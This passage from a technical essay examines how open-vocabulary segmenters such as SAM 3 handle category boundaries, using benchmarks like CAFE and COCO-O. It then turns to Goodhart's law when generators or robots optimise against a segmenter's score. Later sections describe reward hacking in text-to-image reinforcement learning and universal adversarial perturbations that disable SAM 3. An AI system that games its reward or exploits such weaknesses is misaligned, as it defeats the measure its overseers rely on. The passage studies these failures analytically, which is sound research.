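In CAFE, a surface edit has to look like paint or wrapping, so the object underneath stays the same. A context edit changes only the background. COCO-DC, one of the benchmarks in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024), also changes the backgrounds of COCO photographs, but CAFE adds a phrase that the new background suggests. The added phrase can reveal a mistake, because a model could correctly find a teddy bear when given "teddy bear" and then wrongly select it again when given "polar bear". A material edit has to change the whole object, not just its surface, and make some other name more natural. The rules exclude marble toilets and ice tables because people would still call them toilets and tables.

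SAM 3 is seldom misled by surface or context, but its IL_MCC for material edits is below zero. CAFE has equal numbers of valid and misleading phrases, which simplifies the formula. If a model accepts a share *a* of the valid phrases and a share *b* of the misleading ones,

IL_MCC = (*a* − *b*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(2 − *a* − *b*)]

The value is negative whenever *b* is larger than *a*. For the material edits, *b* is 0.663 and the score is −0.241, so *a* is about 0.42. SAM 3 therefore accepted the misleading phrase more often than the valid one, and reversing all its answers would have improved its score. The negative value also makes its cgF1 for these pictures negative, at −10.5. In 37.8% of the material cases, it made both mistakes with the same object, returning a matching mask for the misleading phrase but not for the valid one.

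Four other systems without a separate checker had the same trouble, and each accepted more than 60% of the misleading phrases for material edits. Grounded SAM 2 has a slightly positive IL_MCC (0.058) on these pictures, but only because it accepts almost everything, including 94.5% of the misleading phrases across all three kinds of edit.

### What the crystal dove shows

The three results fit the hypothesis that SAM 3 identifies objects mainly by shape. Shape is enough to identify a vase coloured like a watermelon or a teddy bear in the snow, but it also makes a crystal dove count as a dove. If so, SAM 3's concept of a dove is close to "dove-shaped thing", and training on people's labels hasn't given it the category that someone who wants to protect birds needs.

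But people also name statues and toys by their shape, so a model that had perfectly learned a convention like that of Open Images would accept "dove" for the crystal. Liang and colleagues anticipated this objection and added words such as "living", "real" and "functional" to the misleading phrases. Someone who calls a decoy a duck would still deny that it is a living duck, so a model that accepts "living dove" for the crystal is wrong even under this convention.

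SAM 3 may have learned so little about the word "living" that it treats "living dove" as hardly different from "dove". Most photographed doves are alive, so people rarely mention it, and the training data probably contain few pictures that match "dove" but not "living dove". Hard negatives from neighbouring entries in a taxonomy wouldn't supply them either. SAM 3's results on SA-Co/Gold's phrases with attributes show that it doesn't ignore modifiers in general, but a colour or a pattern is much easier to learn from captioned photographs than whether something is alive.

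Some of the result may reflect how familiar the words are. For surface and context edits, the valid phrase is the object's original name, which is usually a common noun. For material edits, the valid phrase is something like "granite sculpture" or "amethyst crystal", and the common noun is in the misleading phrase. A model that favoured familiar nouns would do well on the first two kinds of edit and badly on the third, whatever it had learned about shape. OpenSeeD, which learned from two datasets with fixed class lists, shows how large this effect might be. Its IL_MCC of −0.613 for material edits implies that it accepted only about 5% of the valid phrases, presumably because its training data included birds and bicycles but hardly any crystals or sculptures.

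CAFE can't separate these explanations, because it tests only one valid and one misleading phrase on each edited picture. A better experiment would test "dove", "living dove" and "crystal dove" on the same photograph before and after the edit. If SAM 3 accepted "crystal dove" only after the edit, it could evidently distinguish the materials, and the problem would be the word "living". If it accepted all three phrases both times, the shape hypothesis would look much stronger.

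Whichever explanation is right, accepting "living dove" is a mistake by the standards of the people who reviewed the pictures. The more precise phrase usually failed here, which is a problem for the view that human labels have largely solved the matching problem, because that view assumes users can clear up ambiguities. A parent who told a robot to protect the "living child" couldn't rely on the word "living" to exclude a doll.

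The reviewers kept only what they considered clear cases, so the 66.3% isn't an estimate of how often SAM 3 would make this mistake in a home. Some of these cases are less clear than intended. An edit is supposed to be invalid if people would still naturally describe the result by its material and original name, and "crystal dove" seems a natural description.

### Adding a model that checks the mask

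Liang and colleagues also tested a system in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, decides whether the phrase applies. GPT-5.5 sends phrases to SAM 3 and receives numbered masks. It has to zoom in on a mask before accepting it and can try other phrases if the original finds nothing. It has ten turns to select masks or report that the object isn't there. In the table, the shares of valid phrases come from the published IL_MCC values and the formula above.

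| Edit | System | Valid phrases accepted | Misleading phrases accepted | IL_MCC | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | SAM 3 | 88% | 10.3% | 0.777 | 53.0 |
| Surface | SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 | 99% | 8.1% | 0.909 | 69.7 |
| Context | SAM 3 | 94% | 7.9% | 0.857 | 61.4 |
| Context | SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12.0% | 0.877 | 66.1 |
| Material | SAM 3 | 42% | 66.3% | −0.241 | −10.5 |
| Material | SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 | 91% | 29.2% | 0.633 | 44.7 |

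Liang and colleagues attribute the very large improvement on material edits mainly to better rejection of invalid masks. The share of misleading phrases accepted did fall by 37 points, but the share of valid phrases accepted rose by about 49 points. When "amethyst crystal" returns nothing, GPT-5.5 can prompt SAM 3 with "statue" or "bird" and then judge whether the resulting mask fits the original phrase. So SAM 3 could often outline the object under another name, and GPT-5.5 judged that the valid phrase applied to it.

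GPT-5.5's instructions included a warning that an object's surface, setting or material might have changed, and the convention that a marble statue shaped like a person is a sculpture, not a person. The gain therefore shows that a checker can follow a convention fairly well when a user explains it in words. It's weaker evidence that the checker would have followed the same convention without being told, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the closer inspection.

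For context edits, the checker accepted more misleading phrases than SAM 3 did alone, but it also accepted more valid ones, so its overall score rose slightly. It may have accepted more because the instructions told GPT-5.5 not to give up over small discrepancies and, if a phrase was slightly inaccurate, to segment a related object instead of reporting that nothing was there. This helps when someone misnames an object but is risky when the phrase is wrong on purpose. For example, a snowy background may make "snowboarder" seem like a slightly inaccurate name for a skateboarder.

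Two of the published cases show how closer inspection can help or mislead. SAM 3 returned a desktop computer's screen when given the phrase "ECG monitor" and a picture of the computer in a medical setting. GPT-5.5, which was checking the result, found no visible heart trace, tried "patient monitor", got no masks and correctly reported that there was no such object. The other picture showed a toy bird with tiger stripes, and the misleading phrase was "toy tiger". GPT-5.5 zoomed in and treated the stripes as confirmation, although the toy had a beak and wings.

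### When a cartoon counts

While CAFE penalises a model for accepting a crystal dove as a living one, the benchmark *COCO-O* (2023) penalises it for not accepting a cartoon dog as a dog. *COCO-O* contains 6,782 images, found through web searches for combinations such as "cartoon" and "dog" and labelled with COCO's 80 categories. The images are of six types, from most to least detailed: weather, painting, handmake, cartoon, tattoo and sketch.

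Depictions (paintings, cartoons, tattoos and sketches) make up 4,860 of the images, or 72%. "Handmake" presumably means handmade models, which would bring the share to 86%. Only the 961 weather images show real objects, in conditions such as fog. So a model that applied "dog" only to living animals would fail on most of the benchmark.

SAM 3 does very well on COCO-O. Carion and colleagues report a box average precision of 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O, while LLMDet falls from 55.6 to 49.8 and Grounding DINO from 45.7 to 35.3. The two sets aren't equally difficult, though. COCO-O's pictures came from web searches, which tend to return a single large object that is easy to locate. Its creators searched for several categories at once to reduce this effect, but COCO-O still has roughly 5% more single-object pictures than COCO. One version of OWLv2 scores higher on COCO-O (42.4) than on COCO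 (38.2). The small drop in SAM 3's score is therefore only a rough measure of how well its categories carry over to new styles. Carion and colleagues also give one score for all six types of picture, so it doesn't show how well SAM 3 recognises real dogs in fog.

CAFE and COCO-O require compatible answers. A model can accept "dog" for a cartoon dog and reject "living dog" for the same drawing, as most people would. But a model that gave little weight to "living" would do well on COCO-O and badly on CAFE's material edits, which is the pattern in SAM 3's results. The GPT-5.5 checker's instructions, however, do conflict with COCO-O. Under them, a marble person isn't a person, so a painted dog presumably isn't a dog either. A checker that applied this rule consistently would reject many of COCO-O's correct answers.

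A robot that must find a child among toys and framed photographs needs both the broad category and the narrow one, and users need a reliable way to tell it which one they want.

### New pictures and new meanings

A difference in conventions can also lower a model's score when nobody has edited the pictures. Pei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming SAM3 in the Wild*, distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. The probability of meeting a certain picture with certain labels is a product:

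P(picture, labels) = P(picture) × P(labels | picture)

In *data drift*, the first factor changes. A model trained on photographs taken at eye level may have to segment houses photographed from above, though "house" still means the same thing. In *concept drift*, the second factor changes. One dataset uses "mouse" for the computer device and another uses it for the animal. Better recognition of unusual pictures may help with data drift, but it can't solve concept drift, because two conventions can require different answers to the same phrase for the same image.

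Pei and colleagues' method, Concept Bank, adapts SAM 3 to the labels of a particular dataset without changing its weights. It needs labelled masks from that dataset, and it works in this order:

1. It cuts out labelled examples of a class and averages their features to get a typical appearance.
2. It keeps the ten or so examples closest to this average, which removes unusual or badly labelled ones.
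3. A language model reads the dataset's documentation and suggests synonyms and short descriptions for the class.
4. SAM 3 segments the chosen examples with each suggestion, and the method scores the masks against the labels.
5. It combines the suggestions into a single query and gives more weight to those that scored well.

Suggestion *j*, with score *s*ⱼ, has weight exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ), where a small τ concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring suggestions. How good a class description is therefore depends on the masks it produces, not on whether it sounds right to a person.

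Pei and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The scores are mean IoU, averaged over eight sets of everyday photographs and four sets of aerial or satellite images:

| Version | Everyday photographs | Aerial and satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 57.5 | 39.1 |
| With synonyms and descriptions | 58.0 | 42.2 |
| Also using the average appearance | 60.1 | 45.5 |
| Also keeping only typical examples | 62.8 | 48.2 |
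| Full method | 64.7 | 52.1 |

In its main comparison, the paper reports a higher figure for the full method on everyday photographs, 67.1, and doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, extra wording alone helped very little on these photographs, and most of the improvement came from using labelled examples to choose and weight the wording.

Data drift should be small on everyday photographs, so the gain there probably comes mostly from differences in what the labels mean. The results on individual datasets support this. The score rose only from 65.4 to 67.9 on COCO's object classes, but from 50.0 to 63.0 on the 59-class version of Pascal Context, which also consists of ordinary photographs. For aerial images, data drift and differences in label meaning are both likely, and the overall gain of 13 points doesn't show how much each contributed.

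SAM 3's weights stayed fixed, so it could already produce the better masks and only needed a different query, much as it needed "glass" instead of "see-through object". Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a calibrated query cannot fully resolve ambiguous or overlapping class definitions, because the labelling rule in those cases is subjective.

### Three names for the same road

Maps made from aerial images give a clear example of such a rule. In *GeoSeg-OV*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) assembled seven datasets from six continents, trained models on one and tested them on the others, using each dataset's own class names. The French dataset FLAIR has a class called "impervious surface", OpenEarthMap has "developed space", and DeepGlobe has "urban".

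These names overlap but divide the land differently. DeepGlobe has no class for buildings or roads, so both presumably come under "urban". FLAIR has a class for buildings but none for roads, so a tarmac road there is presumably "impervious surface". OpenEarthMap has separate classes for buildings and roads, and its "developed space" class covers other built-up ground. The same road can therefore be correctly labelled "urban", "impervious surface" or "road", depending on the dataset.

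Eight CLIP-based models were trained on FLAIR and then tested on OpenEarthMap. Their IoU ranged from 53.5 to 70.9 for buildings, which both datasets label, and from 1.2 to 24.0 for "developed space". The change in images can't fully explain this gap, because roofs also look different from one continent to another. But buildings are compact and distinctive, while developed space is a miscellaneous category, so it might be harder to segment even if its name had appeared in training.

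A nearly identical class name doesn't guarantee a match either. Liu and colleagues treat OpenEarthMap's "bareland" as already familiar to these models because FLAIR has "bare soil". Yet IoU for "bareland" was between 1.0 and 14.5, lower than for several classes they count as new. Datasets can differ in what they include under similar names, or in what the ground looks like.

Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the overlapping names separate, arguing that open-vocabulary models should be able to apply each dataset's vocabulary. This is a reasonable aim if the model receives enough information. A model that chooses from the full list of classes could infer that "developed space" excludes roads, because "road" is also on the list. SAM 3 cannot make this inference because it processes each phrase separately. Even a careful person given only "developed space" and a photograph might include the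 road. The benchmark would count this as an error of perception, although the person made it because they had not read the labelling guide.

These classes mostly describe areas of land, so the test provides less evidence about objects like bears and chairs. But household categories overlap in a similar way. "Toys", "clutter" and "Anna's things" could all apply to the same teddy bear, and a robot putting away the clutter would need to know whether the owner meant to include the bear.

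### Learning a specialised vocabulary from examples

Some names are hard because they belong to a trade or science, as in RF100-VL, a collection of 100 technical datasets. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised SAM 3's average precision for boxes there from 15.2 to 36.5. Carion and colleagues ran the same test on ODinW13, a collection of 13 detection datasets, where the score started much higher, at 61.0, and rose about half as much, to 71.8.

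SAM 3's large vocabulary didn't give it an advantage with the technical names. A small version of Grounding DINO, a much older detector, scored 15.7 without examples, slightly more than SAM 3, but fell behind after fine-tuning, at 33.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro received its ten examples in the prompt instead of through training, and its score fell from 11.6 to 9.8.

The technical names probably caused SAM 3's low starting score, as Carion and colleagues believe, but fine-tuning can't confirm it. Ten labelled pictures show the model both what a technical word means and what that kind of picture looks like, so the improvement could come from either. A useful control would replace each technical name with a plain description and leave the weights unchanged. If that recovered most of the 21 points, the names were the main cause of the low score.

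A user can also draw a box round one example instead of naming the object. Carion and colleagues tested this on ODinW13, scoring only pictures that contained the object. SAM 3 reached 63.1 with only the name, 82.2 with only one box, and 81.8 with both, so the name added nothing once the model had an example. The box again showed the model where one object was, and the comparison leaves out the harder problem of recognising when the object is absent.

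### Which errors examples can repair

In most of the failures in these tests, the model misjudged what belongs to a category. When SAM 3 accepted a misleading phrase in CAFE, it nearly always outlined the edited object, and the result hardly changed when Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.3 to 0.7. The model had found a good dove-shaped region but applied the wrong phrase to it. The "mouse" and "developed space" cases are also about category membership, although changing a category's definition may move a region's edges. For example, if roads no longer count as developed space, the mask has to end at the kerb.

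Testing boundary on its own requires a prompt without words. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrap Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift via Object-Centric Learning*, report results for the original SAM with boxes and points on several kinds of image:

| Images | SAM with a box | SAM with a point |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 74.3 | 55.1 |
| Camouflaged objects (CAMO) | 62.7 | 57.4 |
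| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 66.7 | 53.4 |
| Polyps in the bowel (kvasir-SEG) | 81.6 | 62.3 |
| Objects in front of a robot (OCID) | 86.4 | 71.4 |

These scores are mean IoU. When prompted with a box, SAM does worse on camouflaged objects and skin lesions than on COCO, but better on bowel polyps, which must be at least as unlike everyday photographs. This suggests that the main obstacle is more likely to be faint edges than unfamiliar subject matter, since camouflage hides edges and a lesion can fade into the surrounding skin.

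On COCO, replacing a box prompt with a point prompt lowers the score by 19 points, a larger drop than going from COCO to camouflaged objects with box prompts. Even without words, much of the difficulty is working out which object someone means. A click on a child's shirt, for example, could mean the shirt or the child.

Training can also reduce boundary errors of this kind. Tang and colleagues adapted SAM to each kind of image by training it on its own predictions, with boxes or points as guidance but no detailed masks. With a box, this raised its score from 62.7 to 74.9 on camouflaged objects and from 66.7 to 82.7 on skin lesions. Training on full masks gave 79.2 and 81.6, so people's outlines brought a further gain on camouflaged objects but not on skin lesions.

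Giving a model examples during use corrects which objects it selects better than it corrects their outlines. Carion and colleagues simulated a user who corrects SAM 3 by drawing boxes around objects it has missed or wrongly included. After three boxes, its cgF1 score on SA-Co/Gold was 21.6 points higher than with the phrase alone. The score stopped improving after four boxes, because more examples of which objects to include can't fix a poor outline. Correcting individual masks with clicks then raised the score again.

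Drawing a box round a doll and marking it as an object to exclude might therefore protect a child better than using the word "living". CAFE doesn't test this. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that each picture contains only one edited object, and that none of the tests combine it with an unedited object of the same kind. A robot in a playroom would often have both a child and a doll in view, and would have to exclude the doll without also excluding the child.

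## What happens when something optimises against the segmenter

When a system uses the segmenter's answers as a score, the pictures come to depend on those answers, which they did not in the tests so far. A robot may arrange a room, or a training run may change an image generator, to raise the score. Mistakes that are rare in photographs can then become common, because the system keeps whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

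### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people rely on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four forms of the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each can affect a segmenter's score:

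- *Regressional*: the score is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing the highest scores also chooses lucky errors. If someone keeps the photographs that score highest for "child", a few will show a coat on a chair that happened to look right.
- *Extremal*: optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the score and the goal went together. A score for "teddy bear" may work well on photographs of bedrooms and mean very little on an image that a generator has altered over thousands of training steps.
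- *Causal*: the score and the goal go together without one causing the other. Parents usually turn on the light when they are with a child, and a segmenter finds children more easily in a bright room. A robot that turns on the light raises its score without making any child safer.
- *Adversarial*: someone who knows about the score exploits it. A burglar could leave a doll in the hall to occupy a robot that guards whatever its segmenter labels "child".

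*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form of Goodhart's law the easiest to handle, because Bayes' rule can correct for the expected error. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change abruptly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses "adversarial" for a trained system that manipulates its own score, so the adversary need not be a person. Its experiments used models too weak to do this, and it advises caution about applying the results to stronger ones.

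How much harm selection does depends on the size of the rare, extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law* writes the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the error. If *G* and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ²_G and σ²_ξ, the average value of the goal at a given score is

E[*G* | *M*] = *M* · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ξ)

If the goal and the error have equal variances, a score of 4 corresponds to a goal value of 2 on average. Choosing a higher score still brings more of the goal, but less than the score suggests. This changes if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, which makes huge errors more common than hugely good outcomes. The highest scores then come mostly from errors, and *On Goodhart's law* finds that among those scores, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. So for the robot, it matters whether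 the worst mistakes score higher than a real child.

### Searching for something rare

Selection can go wrong even when no error is extreme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system searches 10,000 candidate scenes, of which 10 contain a child. Its segmenter accepts 90% of the scenes with a child and 2% of the scenes without one. It therefore accepts 9 of the 10 scenes with a child, but also about 200 of the other 9,990, so only about 4% of the scenes it accepts contain a child.

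The same segmenter does much better when children are common:

| Scenes with a child, out of 10,000 | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Share of accepted scenes with a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 | 1,404 | 169 | 89% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The top row has the same share of positive cases as SA-Co/Gold. At that share, this imaginary segmenter would have an IL_MCC of about 0.88, which is better than SAM 3's 0.82. A segmenter can therefore do well on the benchmark and still return mostly wrong scenes when used for search.

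The bottom row applies to a planner that generates thousands of possible plans, few of them good, and keeps those whose predicted outcome passes the segmenter. Keeping just the highest-scoring scene helps only if real children score higher than anything the segmenter mistakes for a child.

### Image generators trained on a detector's score

Text-to-image models provide the best evidence of what optimisation does in practice. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several images for a prompt, another model scores them, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro this way for about 3,000 steps. One of their rewards came from Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector.

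Grounding DINO's score rose steadily, while automatic scores for aesthetic quality and human preference fell. The images became simpler and concentrated on the named objects. Some had duplicated limbs or impossibly shaped tennis rackets, a problem that appeared with every reward in the study. The detector's score hardly responds to such faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound and one faulty image for the same prompt. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, scored the sound one higher in 46 and scored the faulty one higher in 13. Removing a teddy bear's fifth leg would therefore do little to raise the score used in training, as long as the detector still found a teddy bear.

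Other models produced the falling scores, however, and they may have faults of their own. The finished generators look better in a separate test, for which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated their images on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Generator | Reward | Match with the prompt | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Janus-Pro | None | 0.242 | 0.355 |
| Smaller Janus-Pro | Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 |
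| Larger Janus-Pro | None | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| Larger Janus-Pro | Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 |

Training on the detector's score made the smaller generator's images more realistic and closer to their prompts. The larger generator matched its prompts slightly better but lost some realism. Hong and colleagues call the overall pattern reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. That description seems too strong for the smaller generator. The detector's reward produced some of the intended improvement, and the clearest faults were in properties it doesn't measure.

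It better fits their experiment with HPS, a version of CLIP that other researchers had adjusted to predict which images people prefer. Training on HPS produced garish, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

### A case in which the reward held up

GenEval, a widely used test of image generators, has also served as a reward for training them. A segmenter trained on COCO finds the objects in an image, CLIP determines each object's colour with the background masked out, and fixed rules check their number and position (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, *GenEval 2*, 2025). The reward therefore depends on the masks that people drew for COCO.

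Researchers had used this reward to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, raising its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) checked how much of this improvement people could see. He wrote 398 new prompts and had people judge whether each image was correct without knowing which model had made it.

| Prompts | Number | One image before training | At least one of eight images before training | One image after training |
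|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 398 | 58.0% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Without a position | 319 | 65.8% | 85.9% | 75.9% |
| With a position, such as "left of" | 79 | 26.6% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

Training on the segmenter's score raised the share of images that people judged correct by 21 percentage points. Images of objects that the reward couldn't recognise also improved. On 140 prompts about everyday objects outside COCO's categories, the share of images that passed two automatic judges rose from 67.1% to 92.8%. This is good evidence for the optimists, because optimising hard for a score built from human masks produced more of what people had asked for.

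But the new prompts used GenEval's sentence templates, and Bhatnagar cites other researchers who found that the trained model loses accuracy when they reword its prompts. Training also made the model's pictures less varied.

The reward exaggerated the model's advantage too. Bhatnagar had a separate model pick the best of 16 images from the untrained generator and compared its choice with one image from the trained generator. On prompts about COCO objects, people found the trained generator 6 to 7 points better, while the GenEval reward and the official GenEval code put the difference at 10 to 17 points. Both automatic checks passed 81–86% of the trained generator's correct images but only 56–70% of the correct images picked from the untrained generator's. The trained generator had apparently learned both to draw more correct images and to draw them in a form that suits the reward. This is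 a mild form of Goodhart's law, in which the goal still improves but the measure rises faster.

### Selection without training

A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images, picked the best of 16 pictures by judging only whether each one showed what the prompt described. People judged 70.4% of its choices correct, compared with 58.0% of single images from the untrained generator in a different check, so this kind of selection also helps. Raising the number of candidates from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 points according to the automatic judges, so the benefit levelled off without turning into harm.

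But selection changed which mistakes remained. Another VLM, acting as a judge, accepted 18.8% of the trained generator's wrong images and 34.7% of the wrong images that the first VLM had picked. A wrong image is chosen over 15 others only if the first VLM mistakes it for a correct one, and other VLMs often make the same mistake. The pattern held when Bhatnagar used a judge from a different family and one four times as large. A checker's error rate on ordinary images can therefore greatly understate its error rate on images that a similar model has selected.

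### When the pictures change and the score does not

Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators to test whether GenEval still agreed with people. GenEval had matched human judgement on 83% of images in its original validation. It scored Stable Diffusion 2.1, an early model, 2.4 points higher than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a much newer one, 17.7 points lower (75.4% against 93.1%).

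GenEval rejected many correct images, probably because they differed from the COCO photographs its segmenter had learned from. This is the opposite of reward hacking, in which bad images score well. *EPIC* (2026) describes similar cases, in which GPT-5.5 accepted images that GenEval's evaluator had rejected. Optimising for such a score would push a good generator away from correct pictures, even if none of its pictures exploited the segmenter.

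Detectors can still agree well with people. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of prompts that contain negations, uses a detector-based evaluator. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the evaluator's agreement with people was 72.0, compared with 65.6 between annotators. But nobody had trained a generator on this evaluator, and GenEval also looked reliable at first. Developers would need to measure agreement again on the images their own optimisation produces.

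All of these experiments are easier than the robot's problem because an image generator only has to produce a picture. If someone asks for a dog, a picture that people accept as a dog is a success, and there is no real scene behind it that matters. A robot's camera image is only evidence about a child, and the robot can change the image without helping the child. GenEval's success as a reward shows that agreement about pictures can survive optimisation, but it can't show that a segmenter would still distinguish a living child from a doll.

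### Inputs designed to make SAM 3 fail

In two studies from 2026, researchers deliberately looked for inputs that would disable SAM 3, whereas nobody in the work discussed so far wanted the score to be wrong. Both studies found that adding the same small pixel change to many different images is enough to disable the model for many concepts.

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and a related model, all given text prompts. On SA-Co videos, the attacks reduced the average IoU over the three models from 70.2% to 4.6%. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests an attack on samples from five image datasets. SAM 3's average precision for masks fell from 59.4 to 18.7, and its cgF1, measured on two of the datasets, fell from 50.3 to 20.5. Wang,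 Zhang and Yang developed the perturbation only on SAM 3, but the same perturbation also worked on SAM 3.1.

Altering some frames of a video can lower a segmenter's performance on later, unaltered frames. Wang and colleagues altered the first 14 frames of 15-frame clips and measured performance on the last frame. Average precision was still 10.4 points lower than normal, because SAM 3 carries information from earlier frames forward.

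These changes are meant to be too small for people to notice, so a person would still find the child in the altered picture. SAM 3 must therefore depend partly on patterns that people don't use, even where its masks match theirs. This counts against the idea that training on human masks gives a model the human way of recognising objects. It is weaker evidence about the category the model has learned, since people can also fail to recognise a child in a picture altered to exploit weaknesses in human vision.

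Failures like these need an adversary who works out the change using the model's published weights and gets it into the robot's camera images. A robot that tidies toys or moves furniture would be very unlikely to produce the change by accident. Wang and colleagues made objects disappear but did not try to make SAM 3 detect absent ones, so their results show that an attacker could hide a child from a robot, but not that a robot would come to prefer a doll.

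Some ordinary training lies between these cases. An image generator can learn from the gradient of a score, which indicates how each small change to the pixels would affect the score. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that this makes reward hacking more likely than in RL, where training uses only the score. If so, developers could cause some of the same failures without intending an attack.

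### Further training of the segmenter

Engineers often train a segmenter on labels that one model produced and another accepted. This is also selection, and any mistake the second model accepts becomes a training example. For SAM 3's food names, machine-made labels still gave nearly the same results as human-checked ones.

One reason may be that starting from masks for a broader word, as Carion and colleagues did, makes the specific food much more common among the candidates than in random scenes. With the error rates invented for the search for a child, a verifier accepts 90% of true cases and 2% of false ones. If 20% of 10,000 candidates are kefir, it passes 1,800 true cases and 160 false ones, so 92% of the new labels are right.

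If the segmenter and the verifier make the same mistake, such as treating a realistic doll as a child, a good starting pool doesn't help, and more rounds of training would reinforce the mistake. Bhatnagar's result with the VLMs suggests that such shared mistakes are common, even between models from different families.

Training on a narrow set of labels can also make a segmenter worse at categories it could already recognise. The training loss depends only on the examples in the new data, so a change that improves recognition of chairs but ruins recognition of oystercatchers lowers the loss if the data contain no oystercatchers. This may be why fine-tuning the smaller CLIP on COCO lowered scores on OpenBench. Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping the encoders fixed or by including general data, as Carion and colleagues did when training on food.

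Wang and colleagues retrained only the parts of SAM 3 that detect objects and judge whether a phrase applies, to make the model more resistant to their attack. On unaltered images, average precision for masks rose from 59.4 to 60.6 but cgF1 fell from 50.3 to 48.9, so developers who looked only at average precision would have recorded an improvement. These changes may be noise, since they are small and come from samples of 100 images per dataset.

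### Combining several scores

One response to a faulty score is to combine it with others. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO together, which gave steadier and more balanced improvements, but the pictures were still oversaturated and some objects were still misshapen. Neither score responds reliably to distorted objects, so combining them doesn't fix that fault. Hong and colleagues then used about 200 example images to develop a reward for images without visible faults. Adding it to Grounding DINO's reward raised GPT-4o's realism rating for the larger generator from 0.517 to 0.630.

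A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the 9 correct scenes and 200 wrong ones from the search go to another segmenter with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's. The second segmenter passes about 8 correct scenes and 4 wrong ones, so 67% of the final selection is right. If it instead behaves like Bhatnagar's VLM judge, which accepted 95.0% of correct picks and 34.7% of wrong ones, about 69 wrong scenes remain and only 11% of the selection is right.

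Different kinds of checks should make fewer of the same mistakes. When Bhatnagar required both a VLM and a detector to accept an image, 11.0% of the wrong picks and 77.9% of the correct ones passed. A robot with a check this strict would do fewer wrong things but miss more children.

Prompting the same model with several wordings is a much weaker check. Wang and colleagues gave SAM 3 four wordings of each phrase and kept the masks that scored well on average. This didn't restore performance on attacked images, and it lowered average precision on unaltered images from 59.4 to 16.6.

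A reasoning checker such as GPT-5.5, which improved SAM 3's results on CAFE, seems more promising. But the CAFE pictures were not chosen by searching for images that GPT-5.5 would accept, so its error rate could be much higher if a planner optimised against SAM 3 and the checker together.

### Correction by people and changing rewards

People can correct a selection with little work if the segmenter has already removed most of the candidates. In the search for a child, a person would need to check about 209 scenes instead of 10,000 to find 9 of the 10 real matches. The 200 scenes they reject would also make good hard negatives, because the current segmenter gets them wrong.

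A person can only choose from what the system offers. In Bhatnagar's experiment, people who looked through eight images from the untrained generator found a correct one for only about half of the prompts that specified a position, because often none of the eight was correct. People judging camera images can also accept a convincing fake, which is part of the pointers problem.

Another approach is to update the reward as the generator changes. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) does this through adversarial training. With features from DINO, the network that learned from images without labels, its reward raised a generator's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69. Training directly on the GenEval reward raised the score much more, to 0.95, as expected, because the adversarial reward doesn't target GenEval's particular checks. The method doesn't remove bias from other rewards. Optimising for a human-preference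 score still tended to reduce image quality.

### Limiting the optimisation

Developers can also limit how far optimisation moves a system from its original behaviour. The training that Bhatnagar examined used a small penalty of this kind. If π₀(*x*) is the original probability of an outcome *x*, *r*(*x*) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of such training is

π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

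Suppose a robot's segmenter gives the same score to an outcome in which the child is safe and one in which a doll has replaced the child. Optimisation then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the doll outcome scores 0.1 higher, the ratio shifts in its favour by a factor of exp(0.1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.05 and about 22,000 when β is 0.01. A larger penalty β therefore prevents a small scoring error from dominating, but it also limits how much the robot can improve.

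Some experimental evidence supports the penalty. Bhatnagar tested a version of the generator trained without it, which was less accurate on his new prompts, but this was a single run. Real training also follows the formula only loosely. The odds of a correct image rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied widely between prompts.

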